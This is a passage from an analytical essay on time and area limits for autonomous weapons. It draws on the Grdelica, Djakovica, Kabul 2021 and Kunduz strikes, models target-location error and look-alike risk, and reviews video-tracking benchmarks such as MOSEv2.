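The second bomb raises a different problem, because by then the pilot knew that the first had hit a train, and he circled back to attack again. Clark said the pilot aimed at the far end of what was "a relatively long bridge", but that smoke and cloud covered it and the train had slid forward. On a 50-metre bridge, the far end could not have been far from the train. The committee's members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless, though they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. The crew still had control at this point, because the bomb was on the aircraft and they could have suspended the attack by keeping it there.

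Two days later, NATO aircraft attacked vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo for more than an hour and a half, killing about 70 to 75 people. Many of the vehicles were carrying refugees. In the committee's chronology, the first bomb fell at about 11:10. At about 12:40 somebody pointed out that Serbian forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size, and at about 13:00 an order suspended the attacks until the target could be verified. The committee accepted that the crews stopped attacking as soon as they became aware of civilians. That finding seems generous, because about 20 minutes passed between the first recorded doubt and the order.

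The delay may still have been lawful, because doubt does not make it "apparent" that a target is civilian. The standard is stricter before an attack, when Quéguiner says that attackers in doubt must obtain more information. The lawfulness of the delay could therefore depend on whether each bomb at Djakovica counted as a new attack. If it did, the doubt at 12:40 should have held up the next bomb. If the whole operation was a single attack, the crews could arguably continue until it became apparent that the target was civilian. The ICRC's strike-by-strike reading would give civilians more protection in such a case.

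### The car in Kabul

In August 2021, American forces were guarding the evacuation from Kabul airport, where a suicide bomber had just killed 13 of them and at least 170 Afghans. Intelligence suggested that the local branch of Islamic State would use a white Toyota Corolla in its next attack. General McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, later gave reporters a timeline (CENTCOM, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command*, 2021). At 8:52 a.m. on 29 August, a white Corolla arrived at a compound that analysts associated with the group. Drone crews followed it around the city for eight hours. At 4:51 p.m. it backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and at 4:53 a missile hit it.

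The strike killed three men and seven children, all civilians. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The US Air Force Inspector General's fact sheet, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), found that those involved had genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat, but that their assessment was "regrettably inaccurate". The car, its driver and its contents posed no risk to US forces, and those involved had also misjudged who was in the target area. The inspector general blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of law.

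As far as anyone has reported, US forces tracked the car successfully. The error was in selecting it. A journalist asked McKenzie whether his forces had followed the wrong Corolla from the beginning or confused two cars along the way. He replied that they had selected this one because it visited the compound and had tracked it continuously all day. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general, told reporters that the connection between the intelligence and "that house, and that car" had broken down, according to Janes. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* (2021) reports that US forces never tracked the Corolla that the intelligence described.

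This exposes an ambiguity in the identity view. The missile hit the car the operators chose, but they had mistaken it for the car described in the intelligence, which was somewhere else, if it existed. Defenders of the view could say that a strike must also match the description a person had in mind. That would require the person's judgement to be correct, which is much more demanding than requiring the weapon to stay on its target.

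Ahmadi's car was civilian at both 8:52 and 4:53, so the judgement had not gone out of date either. Longer observation made the error worse, because analysts mistook the water containers he loaded for explosives. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that the Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan, so the match that started the pursuit was weak evidence. McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed, but also said his forces had lacked time to study the target's pattern of life. Both statements could be true, because eight hours is ample time to follow a car but may not be enough to identify its driver.

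The facts about bystanders did change quickly. Said's review found a child visible in the footage two minutes before launch, roughly when the car pulled in, and four adults and two children nine seconds before launch. Nobody in the strike cell noticed the child. The NZ Herald quotes Said calling the child's presence "100 per cent not obvious" and adds that knowing about a child would most likely have prompted a further look at the target. CIA analysts reportedly had signs that children were there, but they worked elsewhere and their warning did not reach the operators in time. The duty to cancel is of little use if such a warning cannot reach whoever can stop the missile.

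The Kabul strike is a difficult case for those who want human approval at the moment of attack, because people approved it while watching live video. It does not support limits on a weapon's operating time either, since the missile hit the car within two minutes of its parking. Those who would leave limits to commanders can fairly say that no limit on time or area would have saved the family, but they have more trouble with the finding that nobody broke the law. Euronews' *Pentagon watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) reports that Said considered the conclusion behind the strike reasonable on the information available and added, "It just turned out to be incorrect". If the finding is right, a strike can be lawful under existing law even when both the target's status and the estimate of bystanders were wrong.

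### Errors that time causes and errors that it can correct

Delay can also give people a chance to catch a mistake. In May 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because an intelligence officer had mistaken it for a Yugoslav procurement office. Analysts had prepared the target in mid-April, about three weeks earlier. Shortly before the strike, another officer began to suspect the error and tried to raise it, but the concern never reached a manager who could have intervened. Haste is also a risk. Quéguiner cites findings from Iraq in 2003 that American estimates of civilian harm worked fairly well for targets planned in advance but poorly for targets that appeared suddenly, because there was too little time to make the estimates precise.

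Time before the last check on a target can therefore improve a judgement, while time after it can only make the judgement less reliable. Let *q* be the chance that a judgement was right at the last check, *t* the time from that check to impact, and *M* the average time before the relevant fact changes. If changes come at random and at a steady rate, the chance that the judgement is still right at impact is about

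*q* × e^(−*t*/*M*).

If analysts identify the right car only nine times in ten, *q* is 0.9, and no limit on *t* can raise the result above 90 per cent. In Kabul, the misidentification of the car was a failure of *q*. At Grdelica, the judgement about bystanders failed because *M* was very small.

If instead the last check was certainly right, and a commander wants to be 95 per cent sure that nothing has changed by impact, the delay can be at most about a twentieth of *M*. The averages below are invented to show how widely this limit could vary.

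| Fact that must stay true | Average time before it changes | Longest delay for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A radar belongs to the enemy's air defences | 5 years | About 3 months |
| A borrowed truck is still in army service | 10 days | About 12 hours |
| A soldier in a firefight has not been wounded or surrendered | 10 minutes | About 30 seconds |
| Nobody new has walked up to the target | 30 seconds | About 1.5 seconds |

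A strike normally depends on several such facts, and the one that changes fastest sets the limit. For the ammunition truck in the road example, that is probably the fact about passers-by.

### Which targets keep their status

The ICRC draws a similar conclusion without giving figures. It proposes limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, because it expects that these objects will probably keep the same legal classification from activation to strike, although their surroundings can still change.

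The status of dual-use objects is less stable, and a sensor may not detect when it changes. In April 1999, NATO bombed the Serbian state television building in Belgrade, killing between 10 and 17 people. The ICTY committee considered the attack legally acceptable insofar as it aimed to disrupt a military communications network, but questionable if its only purpose was to stop propaganda. A camera above the building would have shown the same roof in either case. The military advantage may also have been brief, because the station was reportedly back on air within hours.

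A requisitioned civilian vehicle is a target only during its military use. The Kabul case suggests that an ordinary car also offers little evidence of its status, since identification there depended on how people interpreted water containers. A warship can be wrongly identified too, but identifying one does not depend on that kind of interpretation.

People's status as targets can change more readily than that of any other target. A soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or by suffering a disabling wound. Belgium and France are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection only while doing so, and motive can matter. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a base to help the enemy may be attacked during the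 theft, but one who steals them for personal gain may not.

For these reasons, among others, the ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Even a short delay between activation and strike would not solve the problem. A rifle bullet also travels towards someone whose status might change, but the person firing the rifle has just looked at the target. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know who will trigger it, and that person may already be wounded when the weapon is activated. A time limit would also not correct sensor errors. According to the ICRC, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it could look alike to a sensor.

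The stability argument is persuasive for people and borrowed vehicles. It is less conclusive for dual-use objects with a steady military function, such as a bridge on a supply route, whose status may last for weeks. The ICRC would exclude these objects too, but it offers no measurements showing that their status changes too fast for every autonomous weapon.

### The missing measurements

Armed forces could measure much of this from recordings they already hold. For each strike, reviewers would need the times of the last check, the weapon's release, the last chance to divert or disable it, and the impact. They would then note what changed in each interval and whether anyone could see the change. The sample would have to include uneventful and cancelled strikes, because the Grdelica and Kabul strikes are known only because they went wrong. Ideally, reviewers would not know the outcome, since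 Said's team found the child in the footage partly because they were looking for one.

If most of the errors already existed at the last check, shorter time limits would achieve little, and remedies like those the inspector general proposed after Kabul, such as procedures to counter confirmation bias, would help more. If most arose between the last check and release, the case for a second human look would be much stronger. Errors that arose after release, while someone could still intervene, would be a reason for data links and wider camera views. Errors that arose after control had ended would be a reason for shorter flights or a ban on using such weapons near civilians. For now, outsiders cannot sort the errors this way even for Kabul, because the inspector general's full report is classified.

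## How location error grows while a target moves

It is much easier to estimate how far a target may have moved before a strike than how often its status changes. The distance depends mainly on the target's speed and the time since somebody last saw it. Combined with a guess at how many similar objects are nearby, the estimate shows roughly when a weapon sent after one truck is likely to find another.

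### Target location error

Target location error is the distance between where planners believe a target is and where it really is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), an American manual on air attacks near friendly troops, separates horizontal from vertical error and usually gives each as the distance within which the target has a 90 per cent chance of lying. If an operator reports a truck's position with a horizontal error of 10 metres, the truck has a 90 per cent chance of being inside a circle with a 10-metre radius around the reported point.

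The manual sorts horizontal errors into six categories. The last column below, added for illustration, shows how long a truck takes to drive the largest distance in each category. It assumes a speed of 15 metres a second (54 km/h), slightly slower than the kilometre a minute assumed earlier.

| Category | Radius of the 90 per cent circle | Time for the truck to drive that far |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 6 m | 0.4 seconds |
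| II | 7 to 15 m | 1 second |
| III | 16 to 30 m | 2 seconds |
| IV | 31 to 91 m | 6 seconds |
| V | 92 to 305 m | 20 seconds |
| VI | More than 305 m | More than 20 seconds |

A truck's coordinate can fall out of Category I, the most accurate category, within half a second of the truck moving off. Even a parked truck's coordinate may not be that accurate. The manual warns that an imagery tool capable of Category I may not achieve it for a vehicle in a field that the tool's images do not show adequately.

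Engineers often state a weapon's own accuracy differently, as the radius within which half of the shots should land. If errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, the 90 per cent circle is about 1.8 times as wide as the 50 per cent circle, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) explains that the total miss combines the target location error with the errors of the weapon, its navigation and its operator. It describes target location error as particularly crucial for developing autonomous weapons, because their designers aim for very small misses. A weapon that flies to within a metre of its coordinates will miss by about 300 metres if the coordinates are 300 metres out.

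### How the circle grows

Suppose the operator knows the truck's position to within *e* metres and then loses sight of it. If the truck's top speed is *v* metres a second and it can turn in any direction, then after *t* seconds it is no further from the reported point than

*r* = *e* + *v* × *t*.

The truck could be anywhere inside a circle of that radius, so the area to search, π*r*², grows with the square of the radius.

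Naval searchers have long used versions of this formula. *Solution of the Retiring Search Problem* (Morse, 1977) considers a submarine, a small boat in trouble or a lost child seen briefly before a searcher can arrive. According to Morse, the initial error barely affects the analysis if it is less than about half the distance the target could have covered since the sighting. A truck with an initial error of 10 metres meets this condition after 1.3 seconds. A more accurate initial location therefore helps little against a moving target unless the weapon arrives, or begins its own search, very soon afterwards.

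With an initial error of 10 metres and a speed of 15 metres a second, the truck could be up to 85 metres from its estimated position after 5 seconds, anywhere in a circle of 0.023 square kilometres. After 60 seconds, the radius is 910 metres and the area is 2.6 square kilometres. A delay 12 times as long makes the area about 115 times as large.

If the countryside holds two look-alikes per square kilometre, scattered at random, the expected number inside the circle is 0.05 after 5 seconds and 5.2 after 60. The chance that the circle contains none falls from about 96 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. A weapon that starts searching the whole circle after a minute will almost certainly have more than one truck it could select.

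The same formula gives the longest permissible delay for a given search radius. If the weapon searches only within 200 metres of the reported point, the truck could be outside that area after about 13 seconds. But a 200-metre circle already has a 22 per cent chance of holding at least one look-alike. More generally, if there are *ρ* look-alikes per square metre and the operator wants a chance *p* of having none in the circle, the delay must satisfy

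*t* ≤ (√(ln(1/*p*) / (π*ρ*)) − *e*) / *v*.

For 95 per cent confidence, the permissible gap for the truck is therefore a little over 5 seconds. On the road considered earlier, halving the number of look-alikes doubled the permissible gap, but in open country their number must fall to about a quarter to double it.

These figures are illustrative. They assume that there are two look-alikes per square kilometre, that the truck started inside its 90 per cent circle and can reach top speed in any direction at once, and that the sensor accepts every look-alike. The formula gives the farthest the truck could have gone, but the truck is probably closer to where it started. Morse assumed that the chance of finding a target is highest at the centre and falls to zero at the edge. On that assumption, a circle with a 90 per cent chance of containing the truck after a minute has about two-thirds of the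 full area, but would still hold three or four look-alikes on average.

The assumption that vehicles are scattered at random is weaker, because a driver can choose to be near other vehicles. In *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets*, Vick, Moore and colleagues (2002) describe how Serbian forces in Kosovo dispersed in small groups and mixed with civilians. The traffic around such a target may be much denser than the district average.

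### A ship at 30 knots

A ship at 30 knots moves at 15.4 metres a second, almost the same speed as the truck, but a weapon sent against a distant ship may take much longer to arrive. In half an hour the ship can travel 15 nautical miles, or 28 kilometres, so even if its initial position was known exactly, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres. For a 95 per cent chance that the circle contains no look-alike, look-alikes must average no more than one per 47,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Denmark. Some stretches of ocean might meet that standard, but a busy strait would not, unless the weapon's sensor could distinguish the warship from nearly all other vessels.

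The U.S. Naval Institute's *OTH Targeting* (1985), an article on attacking ships beyond the horizon, gives the example of an enemy ship 1,000 miles away whose position is uncertain by 100 miles. It uses the same formula, setting the search radius at those 100 miles plus the ship's speed multiplied by the "time-late". However, the ship had only a 50 per cent chance of being within the first 100 miles to begin with. In the article's plan, a drone would search the area by radar and then look more closely at the most likely ships. The task group would launch a Tomahawk cruise missile only after that, and the missile could take two hours to arrive. A 30-knot ship could travel 60 nautical miles in that time, so other craft would correct the missile's course on the way. According to the article, the method would not work if the search area held 100 targets.

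Navies mistook one ship for another long before such missiles existed. The same article recounts how an American coastguard cutter, the *Northland*, strayed within six miles of the battle in which the Royal Navy sank the *Bismarck*. British ships mistook the cutter for a German escort, trained their guns on it, and identified it only at the last moment. The US Navy grew dissatisfied with its anti-ship Tomahawk and discarded it as the Cold War ended, according to Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2*.

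### Steady courses, random turns and roads

If the operator knows the truck's speed and heading, the weapon can aim ahead of it. The National Academies' *Weapons*, an appendix on naval weapons from around 2000, gives the example of a subsonic weapon that takes about a minute and a half to reach a target 30 kilometres away. A target moving at 40 km/h travels about a kilometre in that time. The weapon will probably miss unless the shooter allowed for the movement beforehand or the weapon can keep updating its aim point.

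When the weapon aims ahead to where the truck should be, the error grows only as fast as the truck's actual position diverges from the prediction. If the operator's estimate of the truck's velocity is out by at most 1.25 metres a second in any direction, the circle of possible positions has a radius of 85 metres after a minute. If the truck can turn freely, the circle reaches that size in five seconds. The error stays smaller only while the truck keeps its course, and a weapon with no further information cannot detect that the driver has turned off.

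The prediction that a target will hold a steady course can fail even when the target is a parked truck. According to the National Academies, Iraqi and Yugoslav forces in the late 1990s learned the timing of the air-planning cycle and of reconnaissance flights, and moved equipment several hundred metres before they expected a strike. An attacker could not have told from the original coordinates that the equipment had moved.

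If the truck picks a new random direction every *τ* seconds, its movements partly cancel out, and its typical distance from the start is about *v* × √(*τ* × *t*). The area it is likely to be in therefore grows in proportion to time instead of the square of time. With a turn every 10 seconds, the typical distance is about 370 metres after a minute, and a circle with a 90 per cent chance of containing the truck has a radius of about 560 metres. The circle covers just under a square kilometre and holds about two look-alikes at the density assumed above.

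However, a driver who knows that someone is hunting the truck is unlikely to wander. In *Expanding Area Search Experiments* (Washburn, 1980), officer-students played a game in which one steered a fleeing target on a screen and the other began searching for it ten seconds later. The best fleeing players picked a random direction and went at top speed for a while, then sometimes paused and sometimes stayed at the edge of the reachable circle. Planners who assume that such a driver wanders at random will draw the circle too small.

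A truck that keeps to a road could be in far fewer places than one crossing open country. If it could have gone either way along one road, after a minute it is somewhere on a stretch of about 1.8 kilometres, and the length of that stretch grows only in proportion to time. Every junction adds another stretch to search. But if the look-alikes are all on the roads too, and each square kilometre of countryside contains two kilometres of road, there is one look-alike per kilometre of road. The 1.8-kilometre stretch then holds 1.8 of them on average, and the chance that it holds none is about 16 per cent. This is far better than the 0.5 per cent for open country, but still a poor basis for releasing a weapon to find one particular truck.

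*Decision Support for Time Critical Strike* (Silvia, 2005) presented a US Navy prototype that started with a circle whose radius was the vehicle's maximum speed multiplied by elapsed time. It then removed ground the vehicle could not cross, such as steep slopes, deep water and dense forest. It also drew an inner boundary at the vehicle's initial speed multiplied by elapsed time, which assumed that the vehicle had kept going and would therefore exclude a truck that had stopped after ten seconds.

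Knowing what the target is trying to do can narrow the search further. *Intercept Considerations for Devising a Dipping Sonar Search Strategy* (Young, 2022) models a helicopter looking for a submarine that wants to get close enough to a ship to fire a torpedo. In one example, only about 105 of the 360 degrees of possible headings would bring the submarine into range. The method does not cover a submarine that has given up the attack.

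### Searching for longer

After a weapon loses the truck, the circle the truck could have reached keeps growing during the search, which limits how much a longer search can help. In Morse's simplest model, the searcher covers ground at a steady rate and the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle. The fraction of the circle searched is greatest when the search has lasted as long as the gap between losing the target and starting to search. After that, the fraction falls because the circle grows proportionally faster than the searched area. In Morse's fuller model, the search has gained at least 80 per cent of its eventual chance of success by that time.

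Washburn's game tested another formula of this kind. In one set-up, where the searcher moved eight times as fast as the target, the formula gives a 71 per cent chance of detection within a minute of the target's escape, but only 77 per cent however long the search goes on. The players' results fitted the formula reasonably well in three of the four set-ups. In the fourth, which had a slower searcher, the players did clearly worse than predicted.

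This is a practical reason to limit duration, separate from any legal one. On Morse's assumptions, if a weapon loses the truck for one minute, searching for more than about another minute adds little to its chance of finding the truck, while it continues to encounter other trucks. The limit would be longer for a weapon that can scan the whole circle almost at once, or for a truck that has probably stopped.

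### Published delays

The importance of these calculations depends on how long weapons actually fly without new information. The available figures come from different years and measure different parts of an attack. The last column again assumes a truck moving at 15 metres a second.

| What took the time | Published figure | Distance the truck could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Flight of a weapon in close air support (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2014) | Typically under 30 seconds | Up to 450 m |
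| Flight of a subsonic weapon over 30 km (National Academies, around 2000) | About 1.5 minutes | 1.35 km |
| Flight of a Tomahawk over 1,000 miles (U.S. Naval Institute, 1985) | Up to 2 hours | 108 km |

Before launching a weapon, people have to find the target and approve the attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in the early 2000s that the US Air Force wanted to strike mobile targets in under 10 minutes. A general who had commanded a fighter wing compared two training flights. In one, British Harrier pilots followed spoken directions from one landmark to the next and needed about 10 minutes just to find the target. In the other, American F-16 pilots who received the target's location by data link found and attacked it in less than a minute. The general also pointed out that a data link can't get an aircraft to the target in nine minutes if it is 20 minutes away. In the 1999 Kosovo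 campaign, where more than a dozen nations voted on targets, approval took 14 days on average.

The delays had visible effects in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired 88 Scud missiles from mobile launchers. According to the Atlantic Council, coalition forces flew about 2,400 sorties over suspected launch sites and observed 42 of the launches. Aircraft got within weapons range in only eight cases, and nobody confirmed that any launcher was destroyed.

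Faster missiles would reduce location error less than one might expect. The National Academies describe naval research on a weapon that would fly at about 11 times the speed of sound and hit a target 300 miles away within two and a half minutes of detection. In that time, a truck free to turn could reach any point in a circle of 16 square kilometres, which would contain about 32 look-alikes at the density assumed earlier. Vick and colleagues also proposed very fast missiles, but for moving launchers they added in-flight updates from a tracking radar.

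Most of these figures are more than twenty years old. Better networks have probably shortened the time people take to pass messages, but a given weapon still takes about as long to fly a given distance. Armed forces do not seem to have published comparable figures for 2025 or 2026, so outsiders cannot tell how long a typical missile or drone now flies between its last update and the moment its own sensors first detect the target.

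### What a fresh look changes

As in the earlier calculation for a single road, *t* is the time since the last observation, regardless of when the order was given. If someone had kept a camera on the truck and passed on its latest position, the Harrier pilots' ten minutes would not have made the truck harder to locate.

If a drone that has followed the truck for two hours sent the truck's latest position five seconds ago, the radius is 85 metres. If the truck went out of sight 30 seconds ago, just after the operator marked it, the radius is 460 metres and the area is about 29 times as large. If observations arrive at regular intervals, the radius never exceeds *e* plus the distance the truck can drive between them. Transmission time also increases the radius, by 30 metres if a picture takes two seconds to reach the weapon.

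A new observation resets the clock only if it shows the same truck. Vick and colleagues noted that radars able to watch a wide area could detect moving vehicles but were very poor at telling military from civilian ones. Cameras that could distinguish a tank from a truck saw only a small area. If a tracker has only positions to work with and gets a new one every five seconds, there is a 4 per cent chance each time that another truck is within the distance the chosen one could have driven. If the chances were independent, this would happen at least once in a minute about 42 per cent of the time. With a new position every second, the figure falls to about 21 per cent. Speed and direction would resolve many of these cases, but in the rest the tracker may report a very precise position for the wrong truck.

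When a search fails to find a target, the area the target could have reached still has to be measured from the last time anyone saw it. In Silvia's scenario, a drone identifies a missile launcher, a Tomahawk sets off towards it, and on a later pass the drone finds that the launcher has gone. The missile then circles while the drone searches. The later pass rules out one spot but gives no new location to measure from.

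### What this means for the four positions

The arithmetic supports the ICRC's call for limits on time and area, but the right limit varies widely. At the same 95 per cent standard, a weapon could strike the truck in open country up to about five seconds after the last observation, and a ship in a sufficiently empty ocean up to half an hour after it. Instead of fixing a time limit, a treaty could set the highest acceptable chance of a look-alike being within reach and require the user to calculate the time limit from that. This calculation would not settle whether the law permits an attack over the resulting area.

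If commanders set the limits themselves, reviewers would need to check the assumed speed closely, because a truck that can go twice as fast as the commander assumed can reach an area nearly four times as large. The assumed number of look-alikes may be even less reliable where sensors cannot distinguish army trucks from civilian ones.

On the identity view, the limit matters only once tracking is interrupted. The permissible gap in tracking may be only a few seconds, and anyone who defends this view has to say what the weapon should do when that time runs out.

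Even when a person approves the strike just before release, the target can still move during the weapon's flight. After 30 seconds without updates, the circle the truck could have reached has a 74 per cent chance of containing at least one look-alike, however carefully the operator studied the truck beforehand. Calling off the attack in flight is seldom dependable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat it as a last resort that only some weapons allow, because the flight is so short that the decision must come almost immediately after launch to move the point of impact significantly. For a truck in traffic, approval therefore determines which truck the weapon will hit only if the weapon can follow it, or receive its position, for nearly all of the remaining flight.

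## What weapons strike when they lose the chosen target

Weapons aimed at one target were hitting another long before drones had video trackers. The best-documented cases involve ships, because a radar seeker designed to find warships may lock onto almost any large vessel.

### Four cases

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft fired Exocet anti-ship missiles at a British naval force east of the islands. The merchant ship *Atlantic Conveyor* was sailing with the force, carrying helicopters and materials for an airstrip. The official despatch in The London Gazette (1982) records that the ships had brief warning and took countermeasures, but that the attack set *Atlantic Conveyor* on fire and killed 12 people on board.

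Accounts differ on what the pilots were aiming at. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* archive lists a declassified military report of two Exocets fired at the aircraft carrier HMS *Hermes*. A minister told Parliament that the pilots had fired at the carrier group as a whole (Hansard, 1983). The minister said that British ships launched chaff, material that confuses radar, and that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" but locked on to the merchant ship *Atlantic Conveyor* at the edge of their search area. The frigate *Ambuscade* also fired chaff, and a page on its website, *Falklands War 1982 Photoss*, suggests that this may have diverted a missile towards *Atlantic Conveyor*.

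Whether the missile missed its target depends on how loosely the target is described. It hit the wrong ship if the pilots chose *Hermes*, but not if they chose the whole group, which arguably included *Atlantic Conveyor*. *Atlantic Conveyor* was probably a lawful target either way because of its military cargo. But the missile could not detect the cargo, and would presumably have homed in on a similar ship full of civilians.

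In December 1988, a US Navy jet on exercise off Hawaii fired a Harpoon missile without explosives at a target ship. The missile hit the Indian freighter *Jagvivek* instead and killed a crew member. The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) quotes the Navy's explanation that the pilot had fired close enough to the freighter's path "for the missile to guide on it instead of the original target". The pilot launched from beyond visual range of both ships. The Navy said the freighter had entered restricted waters, but its captain said he was following a course the missile range had given him, and that 40 minutes before the impact the range's staff had told him he was clear of the danger area.

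Based on the speed and range in the newspaper's report, the missile flew for at most about six minutes. At an assumed 15 knots, a freighter travels less than three kilometres in that time, but more than 18 kilometres in 40 minutes. So the flight time probably mattered less than how recently anyone had checked the water around the target. A Navy spokesman said that thorough surveillance before firing was standard practice, but that an inquiry would have to establish whether it had been done.

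The Tomahawk anti-ship missile had to fly much further. Crews launched it in the target's general direction, and near the end of the flight it searched with a radar seeker similar to the Harpoon's, according to the technical history *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington gives the missile's range as 460 kilometres. Flying that far at three-quarters of the speed of sound takes about half an hour, long enough for a 30-knot ship to reach any point in the 2,400-square-kilometre circle calculated earlier. Other ships could have entered the circle in that time.

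The missile entered service in 1982, and the Navy had removed it from all its warships by the end of 1994. According to a 2016 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the fleet could not then identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and a fast ship could move a significant distance while the missile flew. The land-attack version, whose targets mostly stay still, remained in service. This is some evidence that armed forces will give up a weapon that cannot reliably find the chosen target, although the Navy also had a purely military reason to do so, since such a missile is not much use.

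In the fourth case, the crew of an American AC-130 gunship did the searching. On 3 October 2015, they were supporting Afghan forces in the city of Kunduz. The Afghans supplied correct coordinates for a building that insurgents held, according to the investigation report quoted by Red River Radio (2016). The crew believed that someone had fired a missile at them and had moved out to an orbit eight miles away, where their targeting was less accurate (Spokane Public Radio, *Attack on MSF Hospital a Tragic but Avoidable Accident, Pentagon Finds*, 2015). When they entered the coordinates, the aircraft's system directed them to an open field. They then looked for a building that matched the Afghan forces' description.

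In the Kunduz airstrike, the aircrew found a large compound 300 metres from an open field and asked whether it was the target. Fifteen seconds later they heard that it was, according to *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016). They watched it for another ten minutes before attacking. The compound was a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The crew had chosen it because it was, in MSF's words, "the closest large building to an open field" (*U.S. report on Afghan hospital attack 'shocking,' medical group says*, Los Angeles Times, 2015).

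U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* says the intended building was about 400 metres from the hospital, and that the hospital generally matched the description of that building. The hospital was on the American no-strike list, but the aircrew had no ready access to the list during the strike. They began firing at about 2:08 a.m. and stopped at about 2:38, about 19 minutes after MSF began alerting American officials. The investigation counted at least 30 deaths, and MSF later reported 42.

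The coordinates were right, and neither building had moved. The mistake began when the sensor's view did not match the coordinates and the crew relied on a description of the target instead, much as a missile uses its target profile. Asking for confirmation did not help, because a malfunction had stopped the aircraft from sending video and whoever answered could not see what the crew were looking at.

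In each of the three strikes, something other than the intended target could match what the person or weapon was searching for. Measuring how often a weapon stays on the chosen object requires many trials, not a few cases, and most published trials are civilian.

### How researchers measure losing and finding an object

To test tracking software, researchers mark an object in the first frame of a video, then compare the software's marks in later frames with outlines that people have checked. In long-term tests, which often exceed 600 frames according to *MVTD* (2025), the object may leave the picture or pass behind something, and the software has to find it again.

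One of the hardest public tests is MOSEv2, a collection of 5,024 videos (Ding, Ying and colleagues, 2025). About 62 per cent of its objects disappear at some point, and about 50 per cent disappear and return. On average, the first frame contains 13.6 objects that look like the chosen one. Part of the score is the area where the software's outline and the correct one overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. If each outline covers 1,000 pixels and they share 500, this part is 500/1,500, or 33 per cent. The other part measures how closely the edges match.

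A low average overlap can therefore have different causes. Software can average 33 per cent by marking the right truck imprecisely in every frame, or by outlining it perfectly for a third of the video and then following a different truck. The second error, called an identity switch, matters far more for a weapon.

MOSEv2 partly separates the two by scoring the periods when the object is absent and the periods after it returns. The score for absences is roughly the share of frames in which the software correctly marks nothing. After a return, the software scores well only if it finds the right object again. The table gives percentages. The 2026 competition used different videos, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025.

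| Software | Videos | Whole video | While absent | After return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STCN | 2025 validation set | 29.7 | 79.4 | 8.1 |
| SAM2 | 2025 validation set | 49.7 | 64.5 | 27.1 |
| SAM2Long | 2025 validation set | 51.5 | 62.5 | 30.6 |
| SAMURAI | 2025 validation set | 51.1 | 52.4 | 34.9 |
| SAM3 | 2026 competition | 62.5 | 78.9 | 25.3 |
| VOS-Agent | 2026 competition | 69.8 | 79.1 | 34.9 |

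SAM2, a widely used model from Meta, scores about 91 per cent on the easier DAVIS test. Ding and colleagues found that most later versions of SAM2 were better at finding an object when it returned, but more likely to mark something while it was absent. SAMURAI scored highest after a return, but marked something in nearly half of the frames where the object was absent. A weapon that behaved like this might find the chosen truck again when it came out from behind a barn, or it might already have turned towards another truck.

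This trade-off can be avoided. *VOS-Agent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) won the August 2026 competition by adding other software to SAM3, the successor to SAM2. A large language model described what distinguished the object, such as a logo or unusual clothing, and compared the candidates with the original. This raised the score after a return from 25.3 to 31.2 per cent without lowering the score during absences. For tiny objects, a second tracker proposed corrections, and the score after a return rose to 34.9 per cent. VOS-Agent still marked something in roughly a fifth of the frames where the object was absent. The runner-up, *Competitive Memory Readout for Robust Video Object Segmentation* (2026), compared the object with others of the same class to reduce identity drift. It scored slightly better during absences, at 81.6 per cent, but worse after a return, at 26.9 per cent.

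Some common tests would miss these errors. Ding and colleagues point out that standard scores for trackers that draw boxes around objects do not penalise drawing a box when the object is absent. If a tracker switched to a farmer's truck while the army truck was behind the barn, its score would not drop until the army truck reappeared.

### Small objects, crowds and long videos

A smaller version of SAM2 scores 46.0 per cent over all the 2025 validation videos, 42.5 where similar objects crowd together and 35.1 where the object is small, inconspicuous or camouflaged. After an object disappears and reappears, the scores are 23.2 per cent overall, 21.5 among similar objects and 18.5 for objects that are hard to see.

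What happens to the target during tracking seems to matter more than how long the tracking lasts. The same software scores 42.5 per cent on MOSEv2 videos longer than about a minute, but 82.3 per cent on the long videos in an older collection, LVOSv2. The long videos in both collections average nearly 600 frames, but objects in LVOSv2 disappear and return less often and have fewer look-alikes around them. SAM2Long, which is designed for long videos, does better on the long MOSEv2 videos than on MOSEv2 as a whole.

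Smaller experiments show how individual losses happen. In one clip in *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025), a version of SAM2 follows a bus until something hides it completely, then fails to pick it up when it reappears. The paper's remedy is to give the tracker a separate memory for telling the target from look-alikes, but entries in a memory can become outdated. *EdgeDAM* (2026) tested a tracker for mobile devices on scenes with up to three horses. With three horses and the largest memory, the tracker recovered the chosen horse after two of three losses, because outdated entries competed with the correct one. It recovered the horse every time in the other tests. This single failure in a very small test shows a possible mechanism but doesn't establish how often it occurs.

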